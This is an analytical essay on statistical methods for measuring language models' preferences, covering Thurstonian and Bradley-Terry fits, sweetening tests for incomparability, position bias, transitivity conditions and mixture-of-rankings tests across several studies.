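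The low number of cycles largely removes that worry. A model with a fixed but arbitrary answer to every pair would be perfectly decisive, but a quarter of its triads would be cycles. Large models have far fewer. A rule that ignored the content, such as choosing the description that comes first alphabetically, could also be decisive and free of cycles. But it would give different rankings in different languages, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated strongly across the seven languages tested.

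A more basic problem with the proxy is that decisiveness depends on how large the differences in value are relative to the noise. Flat logits or a high temperature can make a model less decisive without making any options incomparable.

How decisive a model appears also depends on the list of outcomes. It will answer most pairs confidently if the list mixes kayaks with asteroid strikes, but the same model might split evenly on many pairs if the list contains only worthy local projects, such as a library, a wetland, a museum and a playground. An increase in average decisiveness across a varied list is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the few pairs that are hard to compare.

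Later studies often calculate decisiveness from the fitted scale instead of the raw answers. Wang and colleagues do this to remove the effect of position. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) averages how far the fitted probabilities are from one half over all 124,750 pairs of a 500-item list. Its fit gives every item a standard deviation of 1, so decisiveness measures only how widely the means are spread. If two items are incomparable and the model splits its answers evenly, the fit will tend to place their means close together.

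### A noisy ranking that resists sweetening

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes the classical Thurstonian model as having a fixed standard deviation. In that model, an even split means that the two outcomes have equal means. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own standard deviation, so two outcomes with different means can also split the choices almost evenly if at least one of them has a large enough standard deviation.

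Under this second explanation, choices in the sweetening test can look like incomparability. Suppose the fit gives the library a mean of 0 and the library with a reading room a mean of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The wetland has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 3.

1. For the two libraries, the difference in means is 0.5 and the combined standard deviation is √(0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.28. The ratio is about 1.77, so the better library wins about 96 percent of the time.
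2. For the old library against the wetland, the difference is −0.2 and the combined standard deviation is √(0.04 + 9), or about 3.01. The ratio is about −0.07, and the library wins about 47 percent of the time.
3. For the better library against the wetland, the difference is 0.3 and the combined standard deviation is still about 3.01. The ratio is about 0.10, and the library wins about 54 percent of the time.

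The reading room is clearly an improvement, since it decides the choice between the two libraries. But it changes how often the library is chosen over the wetland by less than seven percentage points. The earlier sample-size calculation suggests that a researcher would need several hundred answers to each question to detect such a small change. With fewer, the researcher might well conclude that sweetening had no effect and that the library and the wetland were incomparable. The preferences behind these numbers are nevertheless complete, because the wetland's average value lies between those of the two libraries. The change is small only because the noise around that average is large.

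It is less clear what a standard deviation of 3 would mean. Williams explains it as how variable or uncertain a valuation is. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* treats large values as a sign of poor measurement, and leaves out tasks with an above-median standard deviation when it lists each persona's favourite and least favourite tasks. The logits behind one-token answers hardly vary between runs, so for these answers a large standard deviation only summarises the fact that the model's choices involving the wetland are closer to even than you would expect from the means alone.

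### Noise in one option, or a gap between two

A large standard deviation can imitate incomparability between a library and a wetland, but the imitation fails when we compare the wetland with a better one. A Thurstonian fit gives each option its own standard deviation, which affects every comparison that includes that option. Incomparability is a relation between two particular options, so someone who can't rank the library against the wetland can still easily prefer a wetland with more birds to the same wetland with fewer.

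Suppose extra birds raise the wetland's mean by 0.5, as the reading room did for the library. The combined standard deviation of the two wetlands is √(9 + 9), or about 4.24, and 0.5 divided by 4.24 is about 0.12. According to the fit, the model should choose the better wetland only about 55 percent of the time.

| Choice | Thurstonian fit with a noisy wetland | Library and wetland incomparable |
|---|---|---|
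| Better library over library | 96% | Nearly always |
| Library over wetland | 47% | Could be near even |
| Better library over wetland | 54% | Roughly unchanged |
| Better wetland over wetland | 55% | Nearly always |

The last row separates the two explanations, and the noisy ranking would still fail if the improvement were larger. A better wetland would need a mean about 7.5 higher than the old one's to beat it 96 percent of the time. It would then beat the library about 99.5 percent of the time, so this improvement would settle the choice between wetland and library, which the reading room left open.

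The same conflict arises for any choice of standard deviations. Write σ(L) for the library's standard deviation and σ(W) for the wetland's. Suppose each side has an improved version that has the same standard deviation as the original and beats it 96 percent of the time. The better library's mean must then be 1.77 × √2 × σ(L) higher than the original's. Against the wetland, this raises the ratio inside Φ by 1.77 × √2 × σ(L) / √(σ²(L) + σ²(W)). The formula for the better wetland is the same, with σ(W) in the numerator. The squares of the two increases add up to 2 × 1.77², so at least one increase must be 1.77 or more. That is enough to move a choice from 50 to 96 percent, or from 19 to 81 percent. If the model reliably picks each improved version over its original, but neither improvement has much effect on the choice between the library and the wetland, no Thurstonian fit of this kind can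 explain the answers.

A researcher who reads only the summary scores will miss this failure, because a few badly predicted pairs among thousands hardly affect average accuracy. The fitted means won't reveal it either. Zhou and Ackerman found that their fits almost always gave a higher value to saving more members of the same group, but the better of the noisy wetlands also has the higher mean, so that example would pass the same check. Detecting the failure requires looking at the direct choices between an option and its improved version.

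In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) collected choices of this kind. They object that researchers can easily fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the values extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. They asked models to choose between versions of the same outcome, and to choose 20 times between every version and each of 30 fixed rivals.

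Between two versions of the same outcome, models chose the better one about 97 percent of the time. A high figure is unsurprising, because the researchers had kept only outcomes whose versions another model could order reliably. It still suggests that these outcomes don't behave like the noisy wetland. The results against the rivals were much less orderly. As an outcome improved, a model's rate of choosing it rose or held steady at every step in only 59.5 percent of cases. Larger models didn't consistently score higher, and GPT-5.4 mini outscored GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

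Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to the pattern in the table. It picked the better version at least 98 percent of the time in direct comparisons, but improving an outcome hardly changed how often, on average, the model chose it over the rivals. This could be insensitivity to sweetening, but a simpler explanation is that many rivals were so much better or worse than all seven versions that improving the outcome didn't change the answer. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, and most choices were nearly unanimous. Incomparability is a plausible explanation only where the choice stays near even, and an average over 30 rivals doesn't show how often that happened. The unchanged choices may also have raised the model's orderliness score, since a constant success rate doesn't fall as the outcome improves. That score was 80 percent, the highest of any model.

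Even a clear result in the last row of the table would not rule out one kind of noise. The Thurstonian fit assumes that each option's value varies independently, but the values of similar options may rise and fall together. For example, if a model's reasoning happens to begin with migrating birds, the values of both wetlands may rise. Suppose the two wetlands share most of their random variation, and only a small part, with a standard deviation of 0.2, is separate for each. The better wetland then beats the old one about 96 percent of the time, while the old wetland still loses to the old library about 47 percent of the time and to the better library about 54 percent. These figures all match what we would expect from incomparable options, even though each draw ranks all four options completely.

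## Does always picking the first option mean indifference?

A model that answers "A" whichever option comes first may be indifferent, or it may have a preference weaker than its habit of answering "A". The usual way of handling order effects makes these two cases hard to tell apart.

If the library and the wetland are each listed first 20 times and the model answers "A" all 40 times, pooling the two orders gives a 50-50 split, even though the model chose the same option every time within each order.

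Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found cases of this. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 20 times with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time in both orders, so its pooled score was 0.5. They compare this to a student who always marks the first answer without reading the question. If an examiner swaps the answers on half the papers, the student will appear perfectly balanced.

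Tallying the answers separately for each order reveals a habit of picking the same letter, but random choices can produce the same pattern. Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if most answers have the same letter in both orders. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, each side has a 41.2 percent chance of a majority, so a model that chose at random would count as locked on 2 × 0.412², or about 34 percent, of dilemmas, which is about six out of 18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, which chance doesn't easily explain, but Claude Sonnet 5's nine could be due to chance.

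### The argument that "A" stands for indifference

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to express indifference by picking a fixed letter when a question doesn't let them state it. GPT-4o tended to favour "A" on close pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The appendix gives two pieces of evidence for their claim.

One piece of evidence for indifference is that Thurstonian fits predicted held-out choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. Averaging treats always picking the first option as indifference. The argument is that this should not have improved the predictions if the models had really preferred one of the options.

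In one example, GPT-4o chose between 3,000 dollars and a car, and answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when the sum was 1,000 dollars.

The improvement in fit is weak evidence that always picking the first option means indifference, because a position bias unrelated to indifference would also produce it. Suppose a model slightly prefers the library but also has such a bias toward answering "A". If the researcher asks about each pair in only one order, some outcomes will look better just because they came first. No scale of values can predict those errors, and averaging over both orders largely cancels them, so the fit improves whether or not the bias reflects indifference.

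Essay grading shows the same effect. *LCES* (2025) had models compare pairs of essays and turned the comparisons into scores. On one set of essays, correcting for position raised the standard measure of grading agreement from 0.510 to 0.536 for Mistral-7B, which was especially inconsistent when the order changed. For GPT-4o, which was more consistent, agreement went from 0.648 to 0.645. Correcting for order helps most when order bias is strongest, and we don't need to assume that any of the models was expressing indifference to explain this.

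The car example is more informative because a large enough change in the money changes GPT-4o's answer, so GPT-4o isn't like the student who never reads the question. An order effect on one pair therefore doesn't mean that a model has no preferences about others. But we can't tell from this example what the fixed "A" at 3,000 dollars means.

### Separating the preference from the bias

If a model's answers vary at least a little in each order, a researcher can estimate the preference and the bias separately. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this for models that judge pairs of responses, using a Bradley-Terry model with an added term for position. The log-odds of choosing an option, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other option, are

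- preference + bias, when the option comes first
- preference − bias, when it comes second

The preference is therefore half the sum of the two log-odds, and the bias is half their difference.

Suppose a model picks the library 95 percent of the time when it comes first and 10 percent when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.94 and −2.20, so the preference is 0.37 in favour of the library and the bias is 2.57 in favour of the first option. Without the bias, the model would pick the library 59 percent of the time. Averaging the raw frequencies gives 52.5 percent, which looks much more like indifference.

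Cai and colleagues prove that averaging the frequencies always pulls a preference towards 50 percent but never changes which option is ahead. They also show that the averaged frequencies generally don't fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, even if the model's underlying preferences do. With a bias of 2.57, averaging shrinks a small preference to about a quarter of its size in log-odds.

A bias toward the first option can spoil a sweetening test. Suppose the model is indifferent between the library and the wetland, and adding a reading room to the library raises the log-odds of choosing it by 0.5. Without the bias, the library's share would rise from 50 to 62 percent. With a bias of 2.57 in log-odds, the average over both orders rises to only about 53 percent. A researcher who looked only at that average could easily conclude that sweetening had failed and that the options were incomparable.

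A single pair can't test the formula for separating bias from preference, because two measurements and two unknowns always give a perfect fit. The formula also can't be used when every sampled answer is the same letter, because the log-odds are then infinite. Suppose a model picks the library 99.99 percent of the time when it comes first and 1 percent of the time when it comes second. With the bias removed, it would pick the library 91 percent of the time, which is a strong preference. Yet in about 82 percent of experiments with 20 answers per order, all 40 answers would be the same letter. The researcher would then have to read the token probabilities to find the preference.

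It is risky to assume that the bias is the same size as on other questions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model favoured the second statement by about 3.6 percentage points in one set of political science comparisons and had almost no bias in another. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 chose the first film description 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

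Some researchers instead discard the pairs where the model's choice depends on the order of the options. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63 percent of the time overall, but 83 percent among pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. The 63 percent figure probably understates the preference, because averaging in the pairs decided by position dilutes it. The 83 percent figure may overstate it, because the remaining pairs are likely to be those where the model had a strong preference.

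The bias term also combines two tendencies, favouring the letter "A" and favouring whatever comes first. *GYROval* (2026) describes a dispute over which matters more, and cites an experiment in which the letter had the larger effect. Swapping the options can't separate the two if "A" is always at the top, so the researcher would also have to list the label "B" above the label "A".

### What a choice between 3,100 dollars and the car would show

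The steps in the car example are too large to separate indifference from incomparability. Raising the amount from 3,000 to 10,000 dollars more than triples it, and lowering it to 1,000 cuts it by two thirds. Changes that large could settle the choice even if the model could not rank 3,000 dollars against the car.

A better test would offer 3,100 dollars, after checking that the model picks 3,100 over 3,000 in both orders. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

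| Sum offered against the car | Exact indifference at 3,000 dollars | Weak preference and a bias towards "A" | Incomparability and a bias towards "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 dollars | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders |
| 3,100 dollars | Money in both orders | Mostly "A", but money more likely than before in each order | Mostly "A", with the odds roughly unchanged |
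| 10,000 dollars | Money in both orders | Money in both orders | Money in both orders |

Only the middle row distinguishes the explanations. Exact indifference is also unlikely, because the researchers would have had to pick the one sum that the model values the same as the car. Mazeika and colleagues describe always answering "A" as a lack of strong opinion on intermediate trade-offs, which suggests that it happens over a range of sums. But if the model prefers more money to less, the sweetening argument rules out indifference across a range.

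If the model does pick the same letter in both orders across a range of sums, the preference terms can help separate the remaining explanations. Suppose that, with the bias removed, the model prefers 3,100 dollars to 3,000 by 1.5 in log-odds. If each option has a single score, the preference for the money over the car must also rise by 1.5 when the sum goes from 3,000 to 3,100. If it rises by only 0.1, no single set of scores can explain the choices, and incomparability becomes a more plausible explanation. The bias doesn't have to be the same for every pair, because asking each question in both orders measures the bias for that pair.

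### Do order effects concentrate on close pairs?

They mostly do. The portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster studied showed this pattern, and the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it in models that judge other models' responses. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), Huang, Teng and colleagues measured it in Qwen3-8B on questions with 20 possible answers, such as what a bank customer wants. They estimated how certain the model was by asking about each answer separately, so order could have no effect. Then they listed all the answers together and shuffled them.

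| Certainty about the best answer, judged separately | Answers that changed after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 or above | 7% |

Given the whole list, the model assigned its chosen answer an average probability of at least 93 percent in every group. The model can therefore assign a high probability to an answer in one order even when the options are nearly tied. With only two options, shuffling changed about 5 percent of answers.

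*Maya a1* (2026) found a similar pattern in another model, Laya. Reordering the options changed Laya's answers on 36.4 percent of questions in languages where it was close to guessing, and on 19.7 percent of questions in English.

These questions have correct answers, so the model was uncertain which option was right rather than indifferent between two outcomes. If the same order effects appear when a model is uncertain about a fact, always picking the same letter isn't specifically a sign of indifference.

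Larger models tend to be less sensitive to the order of the options. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance was much more stable in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2 than in smaller models. But Huang and colleagues found that shuffling the options still changed an average of 13.2 percent of GPT-6 Luna's answers across five benchmarks. The model gave identical answers when they repeated a request exactly, so sampling noise can't explain those changes.

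Whether a model's repeated "A" signals indifference or is a habit, order effects should be concentrated on close pairs. With a constant bias of 2.57, a model will usually give the same letter in both orders when its preference is weaker than that, and follow the content when it is stronger. To tell the two explanations apart, we have to compare the size of the bias on close and clear pairs. The bias should be large on close pairs and vanish on clear ones if "A" signals indifference, but it may be about the same size on all pairs if "A" is a habit.

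In Buchanan and Foster's data, Llama 3.1 70B looks more like it simply has a habit of favoring the first option. Its average bonus for that option was about 0.56 in log-odds and differed by only 0.07 between easier and harder pairs. Gemma 2's bonus averaged 0.79 and differed by 0.90, which makes indifference a more plausible explanation for Gemma 2 than for Llama. But the measure doesn't show whether the bonus was largest on the close pairs, as that explanation requires.

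### Changing the bias without changing the options

If a model gives a fixed letter because it is indifferent between two options, it should keep doing so when only the way of asking changes. Won and colleagues found that models often didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a fixed letter on 11 of the 18 dilemmas when they used Anthropic's subscription software, on seven when they sent the questions directly to the model, and on four when they also turned on reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from fixed letters on all 18 dilemmas to fixed letters on four when they used its direct interface with reasoning on.

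The effect of reasoning is compatible with indifference, since a model might form a preference while it reasons. The first drop for Opus is harder to explain that way, because reasoning was off in both cases and the dilemmas were the same. But the subscription software adds its own instructions, which might have affected the model's preferences as well as its bias.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) changed the bias more directly, in models that judged pairs of responses. When a Qwen judge received a prior favouring the second position, ties favouring the first position fell from 10.97 to 4.17 percent of votes. If the lost ties had all reflected indifference, other kinds of tie should have replaced all of them. Ties favouring the second position and other even splits each rose by about 2.1 percentage points. The remaining 2.6 points seem to have become decisions, although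 the confidence interval for that figure narrowly includes zero.

The opposite change, a prior favouring the first position, had a clearer effect. It raised a Gemma judge's overall rate of ties by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 3.1 to 8.5) in an analysis that pooled several experiments after the fact. The responses were the same as before, so the extra ties probably came from a stronger bias overriding the judge's preferences.

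## Can one noisy ranking explain the choices, or do several fit better?

Several rankings often predict a language model's choices better than one ranking with the same noise on every option. That doesn't show that the model has several rankings, because noise that differs between options might explain some of the same choices. A stricter test on moral questions also found that most sets of choices did not fit any mixture of rankings exactly.

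Choices between two options can't show whether a model has one noisy ranking or several, but comparing three options in pairs provides more evidence. If the model tends to choose a hospital over a library and the library over a wetland, each explanation limits how often it can choose the wetland over the hospital.

### Four conditions on three options

Let p be the probability that the model chooses the hospital over the library, q the probability that it chooses the library over the wetland, and r the probability that it chooses the hospital over the wetland. Stochastic transitivity extends ordinary transitivity to choices that vary. Its weak, moderate and strong versions apply when p and q are both at least 0.5, and each sets a minimum for r. The triangle inequality applies for all values of p and q.

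| Condition | r must be at least | p, q, r that pass | p, q, r that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Moderate transitivity | the smaller of p and q | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 |
| Strong transitivity | the larger of p and q | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Triangle inequality | p + q − 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 |

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses a slightly stricter moderate condition: r must exceed the smaller value unless all three values are equal. No finite set of answers could distinguish the two conditions.

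Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which implies weak transitivity. Moderate transitivity also implies the triangle inequality, because p + q − 1 is never more than the smaller of p and q. But weak transitivity and the triangle inequality don't imply each other, as the examples in the table show.

The triangle inequality tests whether choices could come from a mixture of rankings. Any ranking that puts the wetland above the hospital must also put the library above the hospital or the wetland above the library. The share of rankings with the wetland above the hospital, 1 − r, therefore can't exceed (1 − p) + (1 − q), which rearranges to the condition in the table. If p and q are 0.9 and r is 0.6, the model chooses the wetland over the hospital 40 percent of the time, but a mixture of rankings would allow at most 20 percent. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, uses the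 same three numbers to describe a chooser with one ranking who finds the top and bottom options especially hard to compare.

The inequality has to hold for every ordering of the three options, so r also can't exceed p + q. With up to five options, if it holds for every three of them, some mixture of rankings is guaranteed to fit. With more than five, the choices have to meet further conditions.

### What each kind of noise allows

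Equal, independent noise implies strong transitivity. In the Bradley-Terry model, or a Thurstonian model with the same standard deviation for every option, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. The hospital's lead over the wetland is the sum of its lead over the library and the library's lead over the wetland. This sum is at least as large as either lead, so r is at least as large as p and q.

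A Thurstonian model with unequal standard deviations guarantees only moderate transitivity. The choice probability depends on the gap in means divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws. He and Natenzon point out that these standard deviations behave like distances, so the one for the hospital and the wetland can't exceed the sum of those for the other two pairs. The gap in means between the hospital and the wetland equals the sum of the other two gaps, so the hospital's ratio against the wetland is at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios.

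Lowering the noisy wetland's mean to −0.2 in the earlier sweetening example shows the difference. The better library then beats the old one 96 percent of the time, the old library beats the wetland 53 percent of the time, and the better library beats the wetland 59 percent of the time. The last figure satisfies moderate transitivity, which requires at least 53 percent, but violates strong transitivity, which requires at least 96 percent.

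If the options' values can vary together, a random utility model need not satisfy even weak transitivity. Suppose a model draws one of these rankings with equal probability at each choice:

- hospital, library, wetland
- library, wetland, hospital
- wetland, hospital, library

The model chooses the hospital over the library two thirds of the time and the library over the wetland two thirds of the time, but the hospital over the wetland only one third of the time. People sometimes choose this way. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) found that the choices of 4 of 26 people in two earlier experiments violated weak transitivity but fit a mixture of rankings.

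Every draw from a Bradley-Terry or Thurstonian model ranks all the options, so both models are mixtures of rankings. Choices that violate the triangle inequality rule out every such mixture, including these two. Violations of strong transitivity rule out much less, and people violate it regularly, even on questions with a correct answer. In a 1969 experiment that He and Natenzon describe, people judged which of two rectangles was larger. They were right 85 percent of the time when the shapes were similar and 67 percent when the shapes differed more, though the difference in area was the same.

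Strong transitivity also requires every sweetening test to succeed. If a chooser is split evenly between the library and the wetland but always takes the better library over the old one, strong transitivity requires it to always take the better library over the wetland. A chooser who finds the library and the wetland incomparable would sometimes still choose the wetland, so a failure of strong transitivity could come from either incomparability or several rankings.

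### Testing for a single ranking with equal noise

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, using four versions of the prompt and showing each pair in both orders.

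They first ordered the items by Borda count, which is an item's average probability of winning against all the others. For every three items in that order, they measured how far r fell below the larger of p and q, and recorded zero if it didn't. For example, if p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, the shortfall is 0.1 when r is 0.7 and zero when r is 0.9. The strong-transitivity deficit is the average shortfall over all sets of three.

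Sampling noise produces some deficit even if the true probabilities satisfy the condition. To estimate how much, the researchers assumed that the probability of choosing one item over another never falls as the gap between their Borda counts grows. They fitted the best such curve, without assuming a particular shape, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. The models' real deficits were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

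Pooling several prompts could create such cycles, so they repeated the test separately for each combination of prompt and order. The deficit still exceeded the simulated one in all 28 combinations of model and task. The median excess across prompts and orders ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

The test rejects a single ranking with equal, independent noise, but this doesn't rule out every single noisy ranking. The simulated choices are drawn from probabilities that depend only on the gap between two options' scores, so those probabilities always satisfy strong transitivity. A Thurstonian model that gives each option its own standard deviation, such as the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted, can violate strong transitivity and still rank the options in a single order by their means. The noisy wetland would fail this test with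 a deficit of 0.37.

The smallest excesses also deserve little weight, because the Borda count only approximates an item's underlying score. With enough answers, a small error in that approximation can produce a statistically significant result.

The labels are another possible source of failures. The researchers replaced "A" and "B" with random letters, but the procedure in their appendix draws two letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every prompt and both orders. If a model favours the letter "K" over "Q", it will favour the item labelled "K" every time it sees that pair. This would make its choices look inconsistent across pairs, even if it had a single ranking. The researchers describe a check for label effects but didn't run it.

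### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture Bradley-Terry model, which has several sets of scores instead of one. The probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

Here k stands for one component of the mixture, πₖ is the probability of drawing it, θᵢₖ is the score it gives to item i, and σ is the logistic function. With probability αₖ, the choice is a fair coin toss that doesn't depend on the scores. The researchers included this possibility because models sometimes generate text saying that they are picking at random.

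Suppose one component has a weight of 0.6 and scores the library 3 points above the wetland, and another has a weight of 0.4 and scores it 3 points below. Both choose between them at random, with equal odds, 10 percent of the time. The model then picks the library about 91 percent of the time under the first component and 9 percent under the second, or 58 percent overall. A single Bradley-Terry component could produce the same 58 percent with a small gap in scores, so the mixture can only be shown to fit better by testing it on many pairs at once.

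The fit allowed up to five components and favoured using few. The researchers summarised the result as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of component k. This is 1 if one component has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.2 for weights of 0.95 and 0.05. An asterisk marks fits that the researchers flagged because the computation had not converged properly.

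| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

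The numbers near five are the least reliable. On simulated data, the method recovered mixtures of up to four components well, but did less well with five. The fit can also use at most five components, so it can't show that a model needs more.

More components can always fit the same data more closely, so the researchers also tested predictions. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden choice probabilities. They repeated this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry component, with or without the coin toss. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

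This is better evidence than the deficit alone that the choices have structure. A preference for certain random letters, for example, might create cycles but wouldn't help predict pairs with other letters. But the comparison did not include a Thurstonian model with unequal standard deviations. That model also has more freedom than Bradley-Terry and might have predicted the hidden pairs as well as the mixture did.

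Several rankings can't fully explain the deficits either. In eight of the 28 combinations, the effective number of components was 1.00, yet strong transitivity failed in all eight. OLMo 3 on half-lives had one of the largest excesses in the study, 0.077, and only one component. A single Bradley-Terry component always satisfies strong transitivity, with or without coin tosses, so the fitted model does not account for these failures. They could come from unequal noise, pairs that are unusually hard to compare, or further rankings too weak for the fit to detect.

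### Are several rankings a sign of several values?

Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", in which different value systems produce the answers at different times. The human data on the car dilemmas match this description. One component, with 59 percent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 percent, protected doctors, executives and law-abiding people. Gemma 4 had only one component, which resembled the larger human one.

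Other components are harder to interpret as values. One of Gemma 3's spared pregnant women but sacrificed a child in a stroller. Several models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, where there are no values to disagree about. In DeepSeek-R1, two components with a combined weight of 41 percent ranked Denver third among the 50 cities, almost level with New York, and the largest component ranked it 41st. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and they call the structure in the moral choices pluralism. But the fit produces the same kind of result in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by the number of components.

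The components may also partly reflect differences between the prompts. The researchers repeated the transitivity test within each prompt and order, but they fitted the mixture to answers pooled across all of them. Some prompts for the joke task told the model it was a professional comedian. If a model ranks jokes differently when given that role, the pooled answers may need two rankings even if the model uses only one under each prompt.

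Si shows how pooling does this with people. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent of the time. This fails strong transitivity and might suggest that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But four groups of people who never hesitate would produce exactly the same percentages:

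| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Si tested both explanations on this experiment and on one about similar images. In both experiments, differences between people explained the failures of strong transitivity better than hard comparisons did. With a language model, different prompts can take the place of different people.

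Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items, and that they have no independent evidence for the components. They suggest looking for the components in the models' reasoning traces or internal activations.

### Exact probabilities for moral choices

Wasson and colleagues read first-token probabilities for their moral comparisons instead of sampling answers, and they did not pool data in their main test. The five models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning turned off. Each set contained seven acts, one for each of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm. One set included a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike and a boy setting traps for stray cats. Each model produced 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities,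 one set for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation.

The researchers applied three tests to each set. A set fits one ranking weakly if the higher-ranked act in every pair has a probability of at least 0.5, and decisively if that probability is always at least 0.9. To test for a mixture, they listed all 5,040 rankings of the seven acts and searched by computer for weights on those rankings that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

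| Model | Fits one ranking weakly | Fits one ranking decisively | Fits a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

None of the 24 sets that failed to fit a single ranking fitted a mixture of rankings either. All 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted one ranking weakly. If these models had been switching between rankings, we might have expected at least a few sets with cycles that a mixture could explain, as in the example with the hospital, library and wetland, but there were none.

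In the other 23 sets, the more frequent choice in each pair agreed with a single ranking, but no mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities. For example, a model might choose A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.6. Any mixture of rankings that matched the first two would put A over C with probability at least 0.8. A Thurstonian model can't fit these sets exactly, even with unequal standard deviations, because it is itself a mixture of rankings.

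How much this matters depends on how badly the sets failed, and the published results don't settle that. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 describe a model that is almost certain of one ranking, yet they fail the triangle inequality by 0.01. Researchers would normally allow a small tolerance. According to the paper, the test used one, but a placeholder symbol appears in place of its value. At least three sets failed the mixture test even though every probability in them was within 0.1 of what a single fixed ranking would give, so they can't be far from fitting a mixture. The researchers have released the probabilities, so others can count how many sets would pass with a tolerance of 0.01 or 0.05.

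### What happened when the order changed

Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the set of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In eight combinations it changed whether the choices fitted a single ranking, and in five it changed whether they fitted a mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders at three of its six severity levels.

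Some of the changes were almost complete reversals. At the highest severity level, with the acts in the original order, Grok ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst of the seven and an ambassador who jokes abroad about stupid Americans as the least bad. With the order reversed, it ranked the ambassador worst and the husband least bad. In 20 of the 21 pairs, Grok favoured the same answer, "1" or "2", in both orders, so its preference between the two acts reversed.

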